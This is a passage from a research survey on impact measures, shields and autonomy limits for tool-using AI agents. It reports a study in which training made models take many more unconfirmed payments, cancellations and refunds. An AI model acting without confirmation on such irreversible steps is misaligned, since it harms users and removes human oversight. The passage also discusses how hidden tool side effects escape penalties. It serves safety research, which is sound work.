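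Training on correct examples made the model better at shop tasks but less likely to ask before it paid, cancelled an order or requested a refund. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that it had linked confirmation to the names of the office tools. Showing it the effect labels and varying the names helped only a little. The most careful version completed fewer shop tasks than the untrained model. Three other small models showed the same pattern, each taking 1 to 2 unconfirmed actions before training and 6 to 45 after.

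These models did not use an impact penalty, but an agent that has to predict its own later abilities would face a similar problem with new tools. If it had learned what "delete event" does from the tool's name rather than its effect, it might not recognize that "cancel order" can also be irreversible.

### Changes that the agent cannot see

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that impact measures require too much information about the state of the world. This limits them to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, the paper argues, because advanced agents will act in open settings that they can't fully observe. It adds that researchers have done little work on impact measures under partial observation.

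The objection is strongest against relative reachability, which is defined by a list of states. Turner's original definition of attainable utility uses the agent's history of actions and observations, so it does not formally require access to the full state. The agents in SafeLife learned their penalties from images, and Overman and Bayati's method relies on scores from overseers. But none of these methods can penalize a change that does not affect the information the method uses.

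Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns a forecast but also records the user's city, updates a profile and sends a report to an analytics service. If the agent sees only the forecast and the tool's description, it has no reason to expect that using this tool would lead to a different future than using one that keeps no records, so it would estimate the same penalty for both.

Sometimes the agent cannot tell whether its action worked. Trofimov and Novikov consider an agent that pays an invoice but receives no reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it requests a refund, it may ask for money it never paid. The impact of either choice depends on whether the first payment went through. The agent could average over both possibilities, but only the payment service can confirm which is true.

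Shields also depend on observation, but their designers can allow fewer actions when they are uncertain. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields for partly observed environments that permit only actions known to be safe in every state the agent might be in. Shortening the list of assumed actions does not make a penalty cautious in the same way, because leaving out an action can hide a gain. The limit that combines the shortest and longest lists is cautious, but it penalizes harmless actions more as uncertainty grows.

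Osogami proposes regulating how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk, an agent may take T actions in a row. This rule doesn't require measuring the world's state. He argues that the set of actions is well defined when developers build the agent, and the agent can observe its own actions directly.

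When an agent can run code, the number of actions depends on what counts as one. A program that sends a thousand messages could be one action or a thousand, so the developer would have to count what the program does rather than the agent's tool calls. The agent can observe which tool it called but, as the mismatched descriptions show, it may not know what the tool did.
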